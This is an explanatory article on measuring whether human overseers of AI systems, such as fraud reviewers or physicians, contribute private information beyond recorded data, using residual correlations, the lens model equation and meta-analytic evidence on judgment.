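# Measuring what human overseers add to AI system decisions beyond recorded inputs

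## What a human overseer can add, and what must be recorded to see it

A human overseer watches what an AI system produces and has the power to accept it, change it or stop what would follow from it. The overseer may be a radiologist who checks an AI reading of a scan, or a bank employee who checks payments that a model has scored for fraud. Organisations appoint overseers on the assumption that a person will notice things the system misses. Measuring an overseer's contribution tests this assumption by examining how much of the person's judgment a model could have predicted from the data on file, and whether the rest carries any information about how the cases turned out.

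In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three ways it can do so. The overseer can take over when the system fails, catch individual wrong outputs, or work with the system to make better decisions than either would alone. An analyst can study error-catching and joint performance from records of ordinary cases. But the value of being able to take over shows up when the system fails, and a month of routine logs may contain no failures.

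Measurement also matters legally, because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, including by staying aware of over-reliance on the output and being able to override it (the European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the current text). Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this duty will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. The original date was 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). Article 14 contains no numerical test of effectiveness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists, which can confirm that a stop button exists, with empirical studies of whether overseers detect bad outputs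 and override them correctly. Empirical studies are expensive, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another. But someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging any of them, could easily pass a checklist. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) does not count such a person as an overseer.

### The running example

A payments company runs an AI system that gives every transaction a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability of fraud. A reviewer looks at some of the transactions before the money leaves. She can read the file, ring the customer, and then stop the payment or let it go. (Whether such a system counts as high-risk under the AI Act is a separate question, and nothing below depends on it.)

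| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Recorded inputs: the data on file that a model could use at the time of the decision | Amount, merchant type, age of the account, device, country, recent payments |
| U | Private information: anything relevant to the outcome that the overseer perceives and X does not contain | The customer's hesitation on the phone |
| A | AI output | A score of 0.10 |
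| H | Overseer's judgment: her own prediction or verdict, ideally noted before she sees A | "30% likely to be fraud", or just "suspicious" |
| D | Final decision | Stop or release |
| Y | Outcome: what later turns out to be true of the case | Fraudulent or legitimate |

X covers all usable information on file, including fields this AI system does not use. U consists of facts about the case, so it excludes the reviewer's twenty years of experience, though that experience affects how she interprets both X and U. Only the reviewer has access to U, so an analyst has to look for signs of it in H.

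H and D also differ. The reviewer may think a payment is probably fine and still stop it because the amount is enormous, or she may have doubts and release it because the score is low and the queue is long.

### Why comparing accuracy does not answer the question

A reviewer who is right less often than the AI system can still add something to its decisions, as *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows with a small example. Comparing how often each is right is the natural first test, and the reviewer will usually lose. The paper cites a large body of earlier research in which people reliably do worse than even simple statistical models.

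Let the outcome be the sum of something on file, something off file and noise:

Y = X + U + e₁

X is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, U is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and e₁ is standard normal noise (mean 0, variance 1). All the parts are independent. An algorithm that receives only X minimises squared error by predicting X. Its error is then U + e₁, with a mean square of 1/3 + 1 = 1.33.

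The human expert perceives both X and U, but crudely. She registers only whether each is positive or negative, and she adds some noise of her own:

H = sign(X) + sign(U) + e₂

Here sign(X) is +1 when X is positive and −1 when it is negative, and e₂ is again standard normal. Her mean squared error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33. To check whether she was only using the wrong scale, Alur and colleagues stretched and shifted her predictions with the linear formula that best fitted the outcomes. Her error fell to 1.92, still above the algorithm's. But her prediction contains sign(U), which no algorithm trained on X can supply.

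Anyone who knows X can use that information by subtracting sign(X) from her prediction, which leaves sign(U) + e₂, and adding a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's prediction. (A quarter is the best linear weight here because the remainder has covariance 1/2 with U and variance 2.) This lowers the algorithm's mean squared error from 1.33 to 1.21, even though her predictions are less accurate than the algorithm's.

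Now take the contrasting expert in the same paper, who picks up nothing of U:

H = sign(X) + e₂

Her mean squared error, under the same distributions, is also 2.67. The tie is a coincidence, because leaving U out adds 1/3 to the error and replacing U by its sign also adds 1/3. But it shows that two experts can be equally accurate when only one of them has anything to add to the algorithm. Ranking by error would place the two experts level with each other and below the algorithm.

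### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The reviewer adds value" can mean at least four things: that she has private information, that this information could improve decisions, that it did improve them, or that she is skilled. Each claim needs different evidence, and some invented numbers help distinguish them.

Suppose 1,000 transactions have identical recorded inputs, so the AI system gives each the same score of 0.10. This score is right, since 100 of them are fraudulent. Assume also that the company eventually learns which of the 1,000 were fraudulent, including those it stopped. In practice it often won't, and outcomes known for only some transactions need their own methods. The reviewer calls customers and marks 150 transactions as suspicious, of which 45 are fraudulent.

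She has private information. Nothing on file distinguishes these transactions from one another, yet 30% of those she marked are fraudulent, compared with 6.5% of the rest. A random pick of 150 would contain about 15 frauds, or 10%. Her verdicts are right 84% of the time and releasing everything would be right 90% of the time, but that doesn't affect whether she has private information.

Whether the information could improve decisions depends on what mistakes cost. If a missed fraud costs the company £50 and a wrongful stop costs £10, stopping a payment is worthwhile when the probability of fraud exceeds 10/60, or about 17%. The company should therefore stop the transactions she marked and release the others. That costs £3,800 in total (105 wrongful stops and 55 missed frauds), against £5,000 for releasing everything and £9,000 for stopping everything, so her judgment could save £1,200. If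 a missed fraud costs only £20, the threshold rises to 33% and the marked transactions fall below it. The company should then release everything whatever she thinks, so the same information has no value for this decision.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal along these lines: the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could get by using the signal optimally. They write it v, and what one signal is worth on top of another is a difference between two such values. Their interest is in what the AI output adds to a person's knowledge. For an overseer the roles swap:

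v(H | A) = v(A, H) − v(A)

In the example with missed frauds at £50, this is the £1,200. Amin and colleagues also prove that the value a signal adds to another can be any multiple of its value alone, from zero upwards. If the reviewer's suspicion only repeats what is already in the score, it adds nothing, however good it is alone. Conversely, a high score and a reviewer's suspicion might each be too weak to justify a stop but strong enough together. This is another reason to distrust comparisons of the reviewer alone with the system alone.

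Because v assumes optimal use, it is the most the reviewer could improve decisions, while the claim that she did improve them is about what she actually achieved. Suppose that after marking her 150 transactions she sees the reassuring score of 0.10 on each and changes her mind about 100 of them. She stops the remaining 50, and only 5 of those are fraudulent. The company now pays for 45 wrongful stops and 95 missed frauds, £5,200 in all, which is £200 more than without her review. Amin and colleagues split the realised benefit of AI advice into its marginal informational value minus a "behavioral penalty" for imperfect use. The same subtraction works for the overseer, whose information could have saved £1,200 but whose imperfect use of it lost £1,400.

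One source of such losses is correlation neglect, or treating the AI output as independent of one's own evidence when both rest partly on the same facts. A reviewer who is reassured by an account's ten-year history, and then again by a low score that already reflects that history, has counted it twice. Byun and Wilder (2026) write in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that decision-makers routinely miss the available gains even when a model's signal is useful. In their analysis, much depends on how the model's errors line up with the person's. If the model tends to err in one direction when the person errs in the other, the decision-maker has strategies that guarantee an improvement, but a second opinion offers less protection when both go wrong on the same cases.

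Skill, as distinct from private information, is the ability to tell good cases from bad ones given the information available. A colleague who could make the same phone calls as the reviewer, and who marked 150 transactions and caught 70 frauds, would be more skilled than the reviewer even though both had access to the same private information. A night-shift colleague who cannot phone anyone might be very good at reading files and still have no private information. The expert in the Y = X + U example has private information but uses it imperfectly. Perfect use of U would have cut the combined error from 1.33 to 1.00, and her crude use of it cuts the error to 1.21, a little over a third of the possible reduction. Calling her skilled because her predictions contain private information would be giving her credit for her access to U.

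A fall in losses after a company hires reviewers also does not prove that the reviewers know things the file does not contain, because they may be reading the file better than the AI system does.

### Three baselines

That possibility is why "the overseer adds something" has no definite meaning until someone names what she adds it to.

The least demanding test is whether the reviewer adds anything to the AI output alone. She does if her judgment still helps to predict fraud among transactions with the same score. This is the right comparison for a company that has bought a scoring system, cannot change it, and wants to know whether to keep paying reviewers. It does not separate what the reviewer knows beyond the file from what the file contains but the system uses badly.

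A reviewer with no private information can still add a great deal to an AI system's output if the system uses its recorded inputs badly. Suppose two recorded fields show whether the device is new and whether the delivery address is new, and all four combinations are equally common. Fraud runs at 2% when neither is new and also when both are (the customer has probably moved house and bought a phone), but at 10% when exactly one is new. Neither field is useful alone, because the fraud rate is 6% whether or not the device is new, and likewise for the address. An AI system that adds up a separate contribution from each field will therefore score every transaction at 0.06. A reviewer who has noticed the pattern marks the transactions where exactly one field is new, and her marks separate a 10% group from a 2% group. With one extra term for the combination of the two fields, the model could make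 the same distinction without her.

A more demanding baseline is a stated class of models of X, such as all logistic regressions on forty named fields or all ensembles of decision trees up to a certain size. The analyst predicts outcomes with the best model in the class, once from X alone and once from X and H together, and compares the two on held-out cases. If H helps, the reviewer supplies something that no model in that class can extract from the file, though a richer class might. In the two-field example, the reviewer beats every additive model but ties with a model that allows the fields to interact, so the result is close to meaningless unless the report states the class.

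The highest bar is any function of X at all. The reviewer clears it if, among transactions with the same recorded inputs, her judgment still helps to predict the outcome. If it does not, Y and H are conditionally independent given X:

Y ⊥ H | X

Alur and colleagues built their statistical test, ExpertTest, around this baseline and tried it on emergency-room decisions. A positive result holds for any model that uses the same data, including models nobody has built yet. Even with better engineers, the company could not replace the reviewer without collecting new fields. But in most files no two cases have the same X, so every practical method needs a way to handle this.

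Emergency physicians can use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which rates a bleeding patient's risk from nine characteristics. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more dangerous, but whether the patient takes them is not one of the nine. Alur and colleagues point out that this fact may not even be in the patient's electronic record, and the physician may learn it only by asking. A physician who acts on it adds something to the score either way. If the analyst counts the whole electronic record as X, a drug listed there is not private information, because a better model could have used it, but a drug that only the patient has mentioned is private information.

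An overseer who clears the highest bar usually clears the lower ones too, but there are exceptions. Suppose customers who sound hurried on the phone tend to be fraudsters when they send money to a new payee and tend to be honest when they book travel. The reviewer's note "hurried" is informative once the merchant type is known. But the two effects can cancel when cases with the same score are averaged over both types, and the note then appears to add nothing to the AI output.

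### The minimum record

Nobody can settle any of this from a log that holds only the score and the final decision, which many review queues would keep by default. The table lists the minimum the company must store for each reviewed transaction.

| Record | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|
| X, as it stood when the reviewer decided | Telling private information from information on file |
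| A, with the version of the AI system | Any comparison with the AI output alone |
| H before the reviewer sees A | Separating what she knew from how she reacted to the score |
| H after she sees A | Telling whether the score moved her, and whether it moved her the right way |
| D | Any claim that her information did improve decisions |
| Who reviewed the case, and how it reached that person | Comparing reviewers, or saying which transactions the results cover |
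| Y, with its date and source | Any claim about information or skill; only agreement with the AI system is left |

X should contain the recorded inputs as they stood when the review began, but databases overwrite old values. If the fraud team updates an account's "prior fraud" field after confirming a case, and an analyst pulls the file six months later, the recorded inputs now contain the outcome. Any model that predicts the outcome from X will then look nearly perfect, and the reviewer will appear to add nothing. Losing a field that was on the reviewer's screen has the opposite effect, because everything she learned from it will be mistaken for private information and her contribution will be overstated. A note she types during the review, such as "customer could not name the merchant", belongs in X for the customer's next transaction but not for this one.

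Of these items, companies are least likely to have the reviewer's judgment from before she saw the score, because collecting it means changing the screen so that the score appears only after she commits to an answer. Without that judgment, no one can tell from the log whether a reviewer who agrees with the AI system 95% of the time is copying the score or reaching the same view by herself. If the extra step is too slow for every transaction, using it on a random sample is much better than nothing. It is also better to record a probability than a verdict, because "suspicious" covers everything from mild doubt to near certainty, and the difference can't be recovered later from the word alone.

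How cases reach reviewers matters because they are rarely assigned at random. If the system sends people only the transactions that score between 0.3 and 0.7, the results hold for that range and provide little evidence about the rest. If the hardest cases go to the most senior reviewer, her error rate may be the highest on the team. X, A and Y are also worth keeping for transactions that nobody reviewed, since analysts need them to fit the baseline models.

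Existing documentation schemes cover part of this. Gaube and colleagues propose a template in which an organisation describes its oversight staff, their authority, the signals they receive and its incident logs, and records the rationale for decisions. The template covers roles and procedures, so whoever plans the measurement must still specify the fields to record for each case.

The source of Y should be recorded in a separate column. A chargeback, a customer's confirmation and a police report are all evidence about the transaction. But some systems label a payment "fraud" because a reviewer stopped it, so her judgment predicts the outcome perfectly because the outcome is just a copy of her judgment. Analysts must remove those labels before they compute anything.

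## Splitting the overseer's judgment into an explained part and a residual

With X, H and Y on record for enough transactions, an analyst can divide each of the reviewer's judgments into a part that the file predicts and a residual that it does not. Any private information she has will show up in the residual, but so will her slips and changes of mood. A residual is therefore weak evidence of private information unless it correlates with the part of the outcome that the file also fails to predict.

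### The procedure

1. Fit a model that predicts the reviewer's judgment H from the recorded inputs X. Call its prediction Ĥ.
2. Fit a model that predicts the outcome Y from the same X. Call its prediction Ŷ.
3. Subtract, which gives two residuals for every case: H − Ĥ and Y − Ŷ.
4. Correlate the two residuals across cases. This is the residual correlation, C.
5. Fit a model that predicts Y from X and H together, and compare its accuracy on held-out cases with that of the model that uses X alone.

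A reviewer judges a payment 30% likely to be fraudulent. The model of her judgments predicted 12% from the file, so her residual is +0.18. The model of outcomes put the probability of fraud at 10%, and the payment turns out to be fraudulent, so the outcome's residual is 1 − 0.10 = +0.90. Because both residuals are positive, the case raises C. If the payment had been legitimate, the outcome's residual would have been −0.10 and the case would have lowered C slightly.

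The 1,000 transactions with identical recorded inputs are the simplest case, because a model based only on X can't distinguish between them, so every prediction is the group average. Of the 150 transactions she marked, 45 were frauds, as were 55 of the other 850, which makes C 0.28.

The type of model used in steps 1 and 2 determines the baseline. Replacing X with A tests the reviewer against the AI output alone.

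For linear models, steps 4 and 5 are two views of one quantity. The usual measure of accuracy is R², the share of the outcome's variance that a prediction accounts for. If X accounts for a share R², then 1 − R² is left over, and a straight line through the two sets of residuals accounts for C² of what is left:

gain in R² from adding H = C² × (1 − R²)

Because C is squared, a C of 0.28 accounts for just under 8% of the leftover variance, and a C of 0.05 for 0.25%. Squaring also removes the sign, which is a reason to report C as well as the gain. If C is negative, the reviewer's hunches tend to be in the wrong direction. Giving H a negative weight could still improve a model's predictions, but nobody should let the reviewer act on those hunches.

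### Cross-fitting

Steps 1 and 2 need held-out cases, as step 5 does, because a model also fits chance patterns in the cases used to build it. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies of human judgment. In one, five social workers predicted which of 40 psychiatric patients would become violent, using 19 recorded inputs, which judgment researchers call cues. A regression using all 19 cues on 40 cases would, on average, account for 19/39 of the variance, or 49%, even if the outcomes were pure noise. The residuals would be much too small, and the R² would greatly overstate how well the cues predict.

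Flexible methods can do worse. For example, a decision tree with a separate branch for every transaction reproduces every outcome exactly, so every residual is zero, leaving nothing to attribute to the reviewer.

Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst divides the cases into, say, five groups, fits the models on four of them and predicts the cases in the fifth, then repeats this for each group. Each case then has a prediction from models fitted without it, which the analyst subtracts in step 3. All payments from one customer should go into the same group. Otherwise a model can learn from the customer's other payments, perhaps from the same fraud, and the held-out cases are not independent of the data used to fit it. C will also vary a little with the random division, so it helps to repeat the exercise with several divisions and report the spread.

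Cross-fitting corrects only for overfitting. If the models are too simple, any effects of X they miss stay in both residuals and can make the residuals correlated even if the overseer has no private information.

Small samples can also produce a nonzero C by chance. When there is no true relation, C typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, a C between roughly −0.06 and 0.06 is therefore compatible with a reviewer who adds nothing.

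### A linear example

The algebra is cleaner when the outcome is a continuous quantity, such as the size of a loss. Let X and U be independent, each with variance 1, and let

Y = X + 0.5U + e, where e is noise with variance 0.75

H = 0.5X + 0.5U + n, where n is noise with variance 1

The reviewer gives the file half the weight she should, gives her private information the right weight, and adds a lot of noise.

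The variance of Y is 1 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 2, and X contributes 1 of it, so X alone explains 50%. The variance of H is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5, and its covariance with Y is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The reviewer's judgment H alone therefore explains 0.75² / (2 × 1.5) = 18.75%, less than half of what X explains.

Now subtract what X predicts. The outcome's residual is 0.5U + e, with variance 1. The reviewer's residual is 0.5U + n, with variance 1.25. They share only the U term, so their covariance is 0.25, and

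C = 0.25 / √(1 × 1.25) = 0.224

Adding H gains 0.224² × 0.5 = 0.025, so X and H together explain 52.5% of the variance. The best linear prediction is 0.9X + 0.2H. The weight on X is slightly lower than it would be without H, because H already contains some X.

If the company could record U itself, X and U together would explain 62.5%. Private information could therefore add up to 12.5 percentage points here, but her judgment adds only 2.5 because it is noisy. U accounts for only a fifth of the variance in her residual (0.25 of 1.25 units), and n accounts for the rest.

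The size of her residual therefore does not measure the size of her contribution. Only the noise in her judgment varies in the table.

| Variance of the reviewer's noise | Share of H that X does not explain | C | R² from X and H together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.354 | 56.3% |
| 1 | 83% | 0.224 | 52.5% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.139 | 51.0% |

The reviewer whose judgments are hardest to predict from the file contributes the least. A manager told that "93% of her judgment goes beyond the data" would probably conclude that she contributes the most.

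An analyst would need about 160 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a C of 0.224 at the usual 5% significance level, and more than 3,000 to have the same chance of detecting a C of 0.05.

### The lens model equation

Psychologists were splitting judgments this way long before anyone had an AI system to oversee. Egon Brunswik pictured judgment as a lens. The cues stand in the middle, the true state of affairs lies on one side and the person's judgment on the other, and the person is accurate to the extent that she uses the cues as the world does. L. R. Tucker turned the picture into an equation in 1964, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out in the form that researchers still use:

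r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

| Term | Definition | Linear example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Achievement: the correlation between H and Y | 0.433 |
| Re | Predictability of the outcome: the correlation between Y and its linear prediction Ŷ | 0.707 |
| Rs | Consistency of the judge: the correlation between H and its linear prediction Ĥ | 0.408 |
| G | Matching: the correlation between Ŷ and Ĥ | 1 |
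| C | The correlation between the residuals Y − Ŷ and H − Ĥ | 0.224 |

The derivation takes a few lines. Rescale Y and H so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, which makes their correlation equal to their covariance. Write each as a prediction plus a residual:

Y = Ŷ + (Y − Ŷ)

H = Ĥ + (H − Ĥ)

Multiplying these out gives four covariances. Two of them pair one side's prediction with the other side's residual. Both are zero, because least squares leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with every cue in the regression, and so with any weighted sum of the cues. The other two are the covariance of the predictions and the covariance of the residuals. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The predictions have correlation G and standard deviations Re and Rs, so their covariance is G·Re·Rs. The residuals have correlation C and standard deviations √(1 − Re²) and √(1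 − Rs²), so their covariance is C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

In the linear example, the reviewer's correlation with the outcome is 0.433, of which the predictions contribute 0.289 and the residuals 0.144. A third of the correlation therefore comes from the part of her judgment that cannot be predicted from the file.

The equation holds exactly only when both sides use least squares on the same cues and the same cases. With cross-fitted predictions, or with decision trees in place of regressions, the two mixed covariances are no longer exactly zero, so the terms will not add up exactly to r, though C is still worth computing.

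In the example, G is at its maximum of 1 because there is only one cue and the reviewer uses it in the right direction. With several cues, G falls when the judge weights them differently from the way they bear on the outcome. Rs is harder to interpret because both the reviewer's noise and her response to U lower it. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) describes Rs as the judge's reliability, meaning how consistently she reaches the same decision from the same information. But even if the reviewer's judgments had no noise, X would explain only half their variance, and her Rs would rise from 0.408 to only 0.71.

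Judgment researchers usually took C to be a kind of knowledge. Kaufmann and colleagues call it both "non-linear knowledge" and "unmodeled knowledge", which correspond to Karelaia and Hogarth's two explanations for a nonzero C. The judge may combine the cues in a way that a linear model cannot represent, as when a new device matters only if the delivery address is old. Or she may use a variable that the investigators left out. Only the omitted variable can be private information, and only if it is missing from the file as well as from the regression. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using a single value of C, though they can remove the non-linear part by adding the right interaction terms to both models.

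### How large C turns out to be

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model statistics from 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 individual judgments. The figures here come from their 2007 paper; the version published in *Psychological Bulletin*, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments. The last column of the table is the correlation a linear model of the judge would achieve minus the judge's own.

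| Environments | Number | r | G | Re | Rs | C | Model of judge minus judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 259 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Novice judges | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Expert judges | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Cues given to the judge | 211 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Cues the judge had to work out | 40 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

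An average C of 0.05 is low, but most of these studies gave judges little chance to score higher. In 208 of the 259 environments the setting was a laboratory, often with two or three cues. Many of the experimental papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered it as zero. They defend this by pointing to how experimenters generated the data, and they are right. If the experimenter builds the outcome from the displayed cues plus random noise, there is no U for anyone to perceive. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a bank employee with a telephone might know.

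C was higher where judges could have known something extra. It averaged 0.13 where people had to infer the values of the cues, and often identify the cues, themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that those judges relied on information the investigators had not included. A reviewer who phones a customer could likewise use information missing from the recorded inputs. The average for experts was 0.17, but it came from only 27 environments, and experts may have worked on different kinds of task.

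C also varied widely across environments, from −0.11 to 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since the gain in R² depends on C², the average of C² (about 0.028) matters more than the square of the average C (0.0025). A few tasks with a large C account for most of what judges added. Individual judges are even harder to assess from this literature because the average participant made 88 judgments, and with that many, chance alone moves C by about 0.1 in either direction.

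Kaufmann and colleagues ran a later meta-analysis of 31 studies in which judges received no feedback during the task. Judges' achievement averaged 0.39, or 0.45 after corrections for measurement error and similar flaws in the studies. Citing an earlier average of 0.08 for C, they judged the term small enough to drop and treated it as error in their equations. This matters little for estimating how accurate people are, which was their purpose. But it leaves one of the most careful analyses of this literature without an estimate of C, the term that an overseer's private information would affect.

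### Replacing judges with models of themselves

The main practical use of the lens model was to replace people. An analyst fits a linear model to a judge's past decisions and then lets the model decide in her place. Judgment researchers call this bootstrapping (it has nothing to do with the statistical resampling method of the same name). The model applies the judge's own weights to every case without tiring, so its consistency is 1, and it loses whatever was in her residual. Its correlation with the outcome is G·Re. Subtracting the lens model equation shows when the swap pays:

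G·Re − r = G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The first term on the right is what the judge loses by being inconsistent, and the second is what she gains from her residual. With the average values for novices, she loses about 0.14 and gains 0.01. With the average values for experts, she loses about 0.09 and gains 0.06, which offsets most of the model's advantage.

Kaufmann and Wittmann found the same pattern in 52 judgment tasks with 1,110 models of judges. The models were more accurate than the people in 42 tasks, by 0.07 on average, with an advantage of 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. The confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, and Kaufmann and Wittmann do not claim clear evidence of a difference by expertise. Results varied widely between tasks. Models of students beat the students by 0.16 to 0.24 at estimating runners' marathon times. Models of weather forecasters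 were no more accurate than the forecasters, and agency managers predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed beat their own models by 0.08. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and other flaws, using a subset of the studies, the models' average advantage rose to 0.23. The uncorrected figure is probably closer to what a company would find in its own logs, where outcomes also contain errors.

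There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. G and Re mostly come from regressions fitted and assessed on the same cases, which makes the models look more accurate than they are, and Karelaia and Hogarth write that only out-of-sample cross-validation can really test the models. The choice of tasks also matters. *Judgement or models* (1996) points out that much of the case against managers' judgment rests on research in which the cues were well established and specified beforehand and there was little contextual information.

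Judges may improve predictions even where models of them are more accurate. In the linear example, a model of the reviewer is just a rescaled X. It correlates 0.71 with the outcome, compared with 0.43 for her own judgment. That gap is larger than almost any in the meta-analyses, yet adding her judgment to the model still improves the prediction. Bootstrapping research compares the person with the model, but a company with an overseer can use both.

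### Combining model and manager

In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) proposed a method for isolating managers' intuition and combined simple database models with managers' judgments in five business forecasting situations. The combination outperformed both the model alone and the manager alone in all five. In cross-validated analyses, it raised R² by an average of 0.09 (16%) over the better of the two.

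Those two figures imply that the better single input explained about 56% of the variance. If that input was the model, the managers accounted for 0.09 of the remaining 0.44, which corresponds to a residual correlation of about 0.45. (If the manager was sometimes the better input, the gain over the model was larger.) The 0.45 is a rough estimate from averages, but it is far above the 0.05 in the lens model studies. The difference in tasks probably explains this, since business managers can know things about products and customers that laboratory cue sheets don't include.

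Blattberg and Hoch, whose paper is subtitled *50% Model + 50% Manager*, assess equal weighting as a rule of thumb. It avoids the need to estimate weights, but it can make predictions worse. In the linear example, the plain average of X and H explains 43.75% of the variance, less than X alone, because it gives far too much weight to a noisy reviewer. Seifert and Hadida (2013), in *On the relative importance of linear model and human judge(s)*, object that research on the 50:50 split has neglected the structure of the task and the expertise and number of judges.

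If combining the model's forecasts with the managers' improves accuracy, this does not prove that the managers had private information. Franses (2011), in *Averaging model forecasts and expert forecasts*, offers another explanation for why averages do well even when the experts are biased. He divides an expert's forecast into a part that a model of the expert could reproduce, called the bootstrapping equation, and a remainder of unobserved intuition. When the equation dominates, the expert's implicit model makes the average more accurate. Franses supports this with 1,221 cases of sales forecasts for individual products.

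A small example shows how this can happen without any intuition at all. Let the outcome be the sum of two recorded inputs and some noise:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + e

The company's model overweights the first input and predicts 1.5X₁ + 0.5X₂. The expert overweights the second and predicts 0.5X₁ + 1.5X₂. Their average is X₁ + X₂, the best possible prediction from the recorded inputs. Averaging in the expert's prediction improves the forecast considerably, even though her residual is zero in every case.

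An analyst can use the residual procedure to tell the two explanations apart. The analyst combines the AI output first with Ĥ, the predicted judgment from step 1, and then with H itself, and compares the two combinations on held-out cases. If Ĥ does as well as H, the gain comes from how the reviewer weights the information in the file, and a better model could replace her. If H does better, her residual contains something useful that the model of her judgments does not capture.

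Blattberg and Hoch's result and Franses's explanation can both be right, for different experts. *Bringing judgment into combination forecasts* finds that judgments based on contextual knowledge are a better input to a combined forecast than judgments based on technical knowledge. The more the series varies, the more contextual knowledge the combination needs.

### When the expert has already seen the model

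In sales forecasting, the expert often receives the model's forecast before making her own. Legerstee, Franses and Paap (2011), in *Do experts incorporate statistical model forecasts and should they?*, describe the relation with a version of the same split:

expert forecast = α + β × model forecast + intuition

An expert who follows the model closely, apart from occasional adjustments, has α = 0 and β = 1, while one who ignores it has β = 0. α is positive if the expert always adds a margin because running out of stock is worse than having too much. Legerstee and colleagues summarise earlier work with product sales data, which put β at about 0.4 on average, with large differences between estimates. In a related survey, half the managers who responded said they did not rely on the model forecasts when making their own.

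β can be high even for an expert who never looks at the model, so independent work from the same data can look like copying. Managers in the survey said they used recent sales figures in their adjustments even though they knew the model had already used them. Their "intuition" is then correlated with the model forecast because both contain the same sales history, and ordinary regression attributes the overlap to β. The expert may also count that history twice, an error known as correlation neglect.

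This confusion does little harm when measuring what the expert adds to the model, because the regression only has to remove the part of the expert's judgment that the model forecast predicts, for whatever reason. It does harm when someone reads β as a measure of deference. If the payments reviewer noted her judgment before the score appeared, the analyst can fit the same regression to that judgment. A high β will drop in this second regression if she copies the score, but stay high if she reads the file as the AI system does.

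## How a residual can mislead about private information

A positive residual correlation means the overseer's judgment and the outcome have something in common that the baseline missed. Private information is only one explanation. The baseline may be too simple, the file may contain errors or late entries, or the overseer's own verdict may have influenced the outcome label. Depending on the fault, the correlation can overstate or understate how much private information the overseer has.

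### A baseline of the wrong form

In the linear worked example, a reviewer with private information U had a C of 0.224. Now take U away, so that she knows nothing beyond the file. Let X be standard normal and put a curved function of X where U used to be:

Q = (X² − 1)/√2

Y = X + 0.5Q + e, where e has variance 0.75

H = 0.5X + 0.5Q + n, where n has variance 1

Like U, Q has mean 0 and variance 1. It is also uncorrelated with X, because X and X³ both average zero when X is symmetrical around zero. The linear baseline therefore predicts none of Q and leaves residuals of 0.5Q + e and 0.5Q + n. These have the same variances and covariance as before, so C is again 0.224.

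| What the reviewer uses besides X itself | Baseline | C | R² without H | R² with H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information U | Linear | 0.224 | 50% | 52.5% |
| Private information U | Flexible | 0.224 | 50% | 52.5% |
| The curve Q, computed from X | Linear | 0.224 | 50% | 52.5% |
| The curve Q, computed from X | Flexible | 0 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

With a linear baseline, we cannot tell from these figures whether a reviewer phones customers or has merely noticed that very high and very low values of X are both risky.

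A plot of the residuals against X does show the fault. In the curved example, the outcome's residual averages −0.35 where X is 0 and +1.06 where X is 2 or −2, and the reviewer's residual follows the same curve. If U were independent of X, both plots would be flat. Forty fields produce too many plots and combinations to inspect, so the practical check is to refit with richer models, always with cross-fitting, and see whether C falls. If C is still falling at the richest model the data can support, the analyst should not attribute the remainder to private information.

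This failure occurs only when both models miss the same thing. If the outcome model includes the curve, its residual is just e, which is uncorrelated with anything computed from X, including whatever the model of the reviewer missed. The same holds if only the model of the reviewer includes the curve. One good model is therefore enough to remove the false correlation, and the analyst should focus on whichever model has more data. That will often be the outcome model, because a company may know how thousands of unreviewed payments turned out.

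Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, suggest choosing a class of models that reflects the expert's limits. If the class contains every rule she could plausibly work out from the recorded inputs, a judgment that no model in it can reproduce must draw on information beyond those inputs. Nobody can verify her limits exactly, but a reviewer with two minutes per payment is not evaluating five hundred decision trees in her head, so the class can leave out models that complex.

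### A recorded input that the model left out

Analysts often use an extract of the database, or the AI system's own list of inputs, as X. Any other field on the reviewer's screen then looks like private information. If U in the linear example were a count of failed log-ins, stored in the database but missing from the extract, C would be 0.224 without that field in X and 0 with it.

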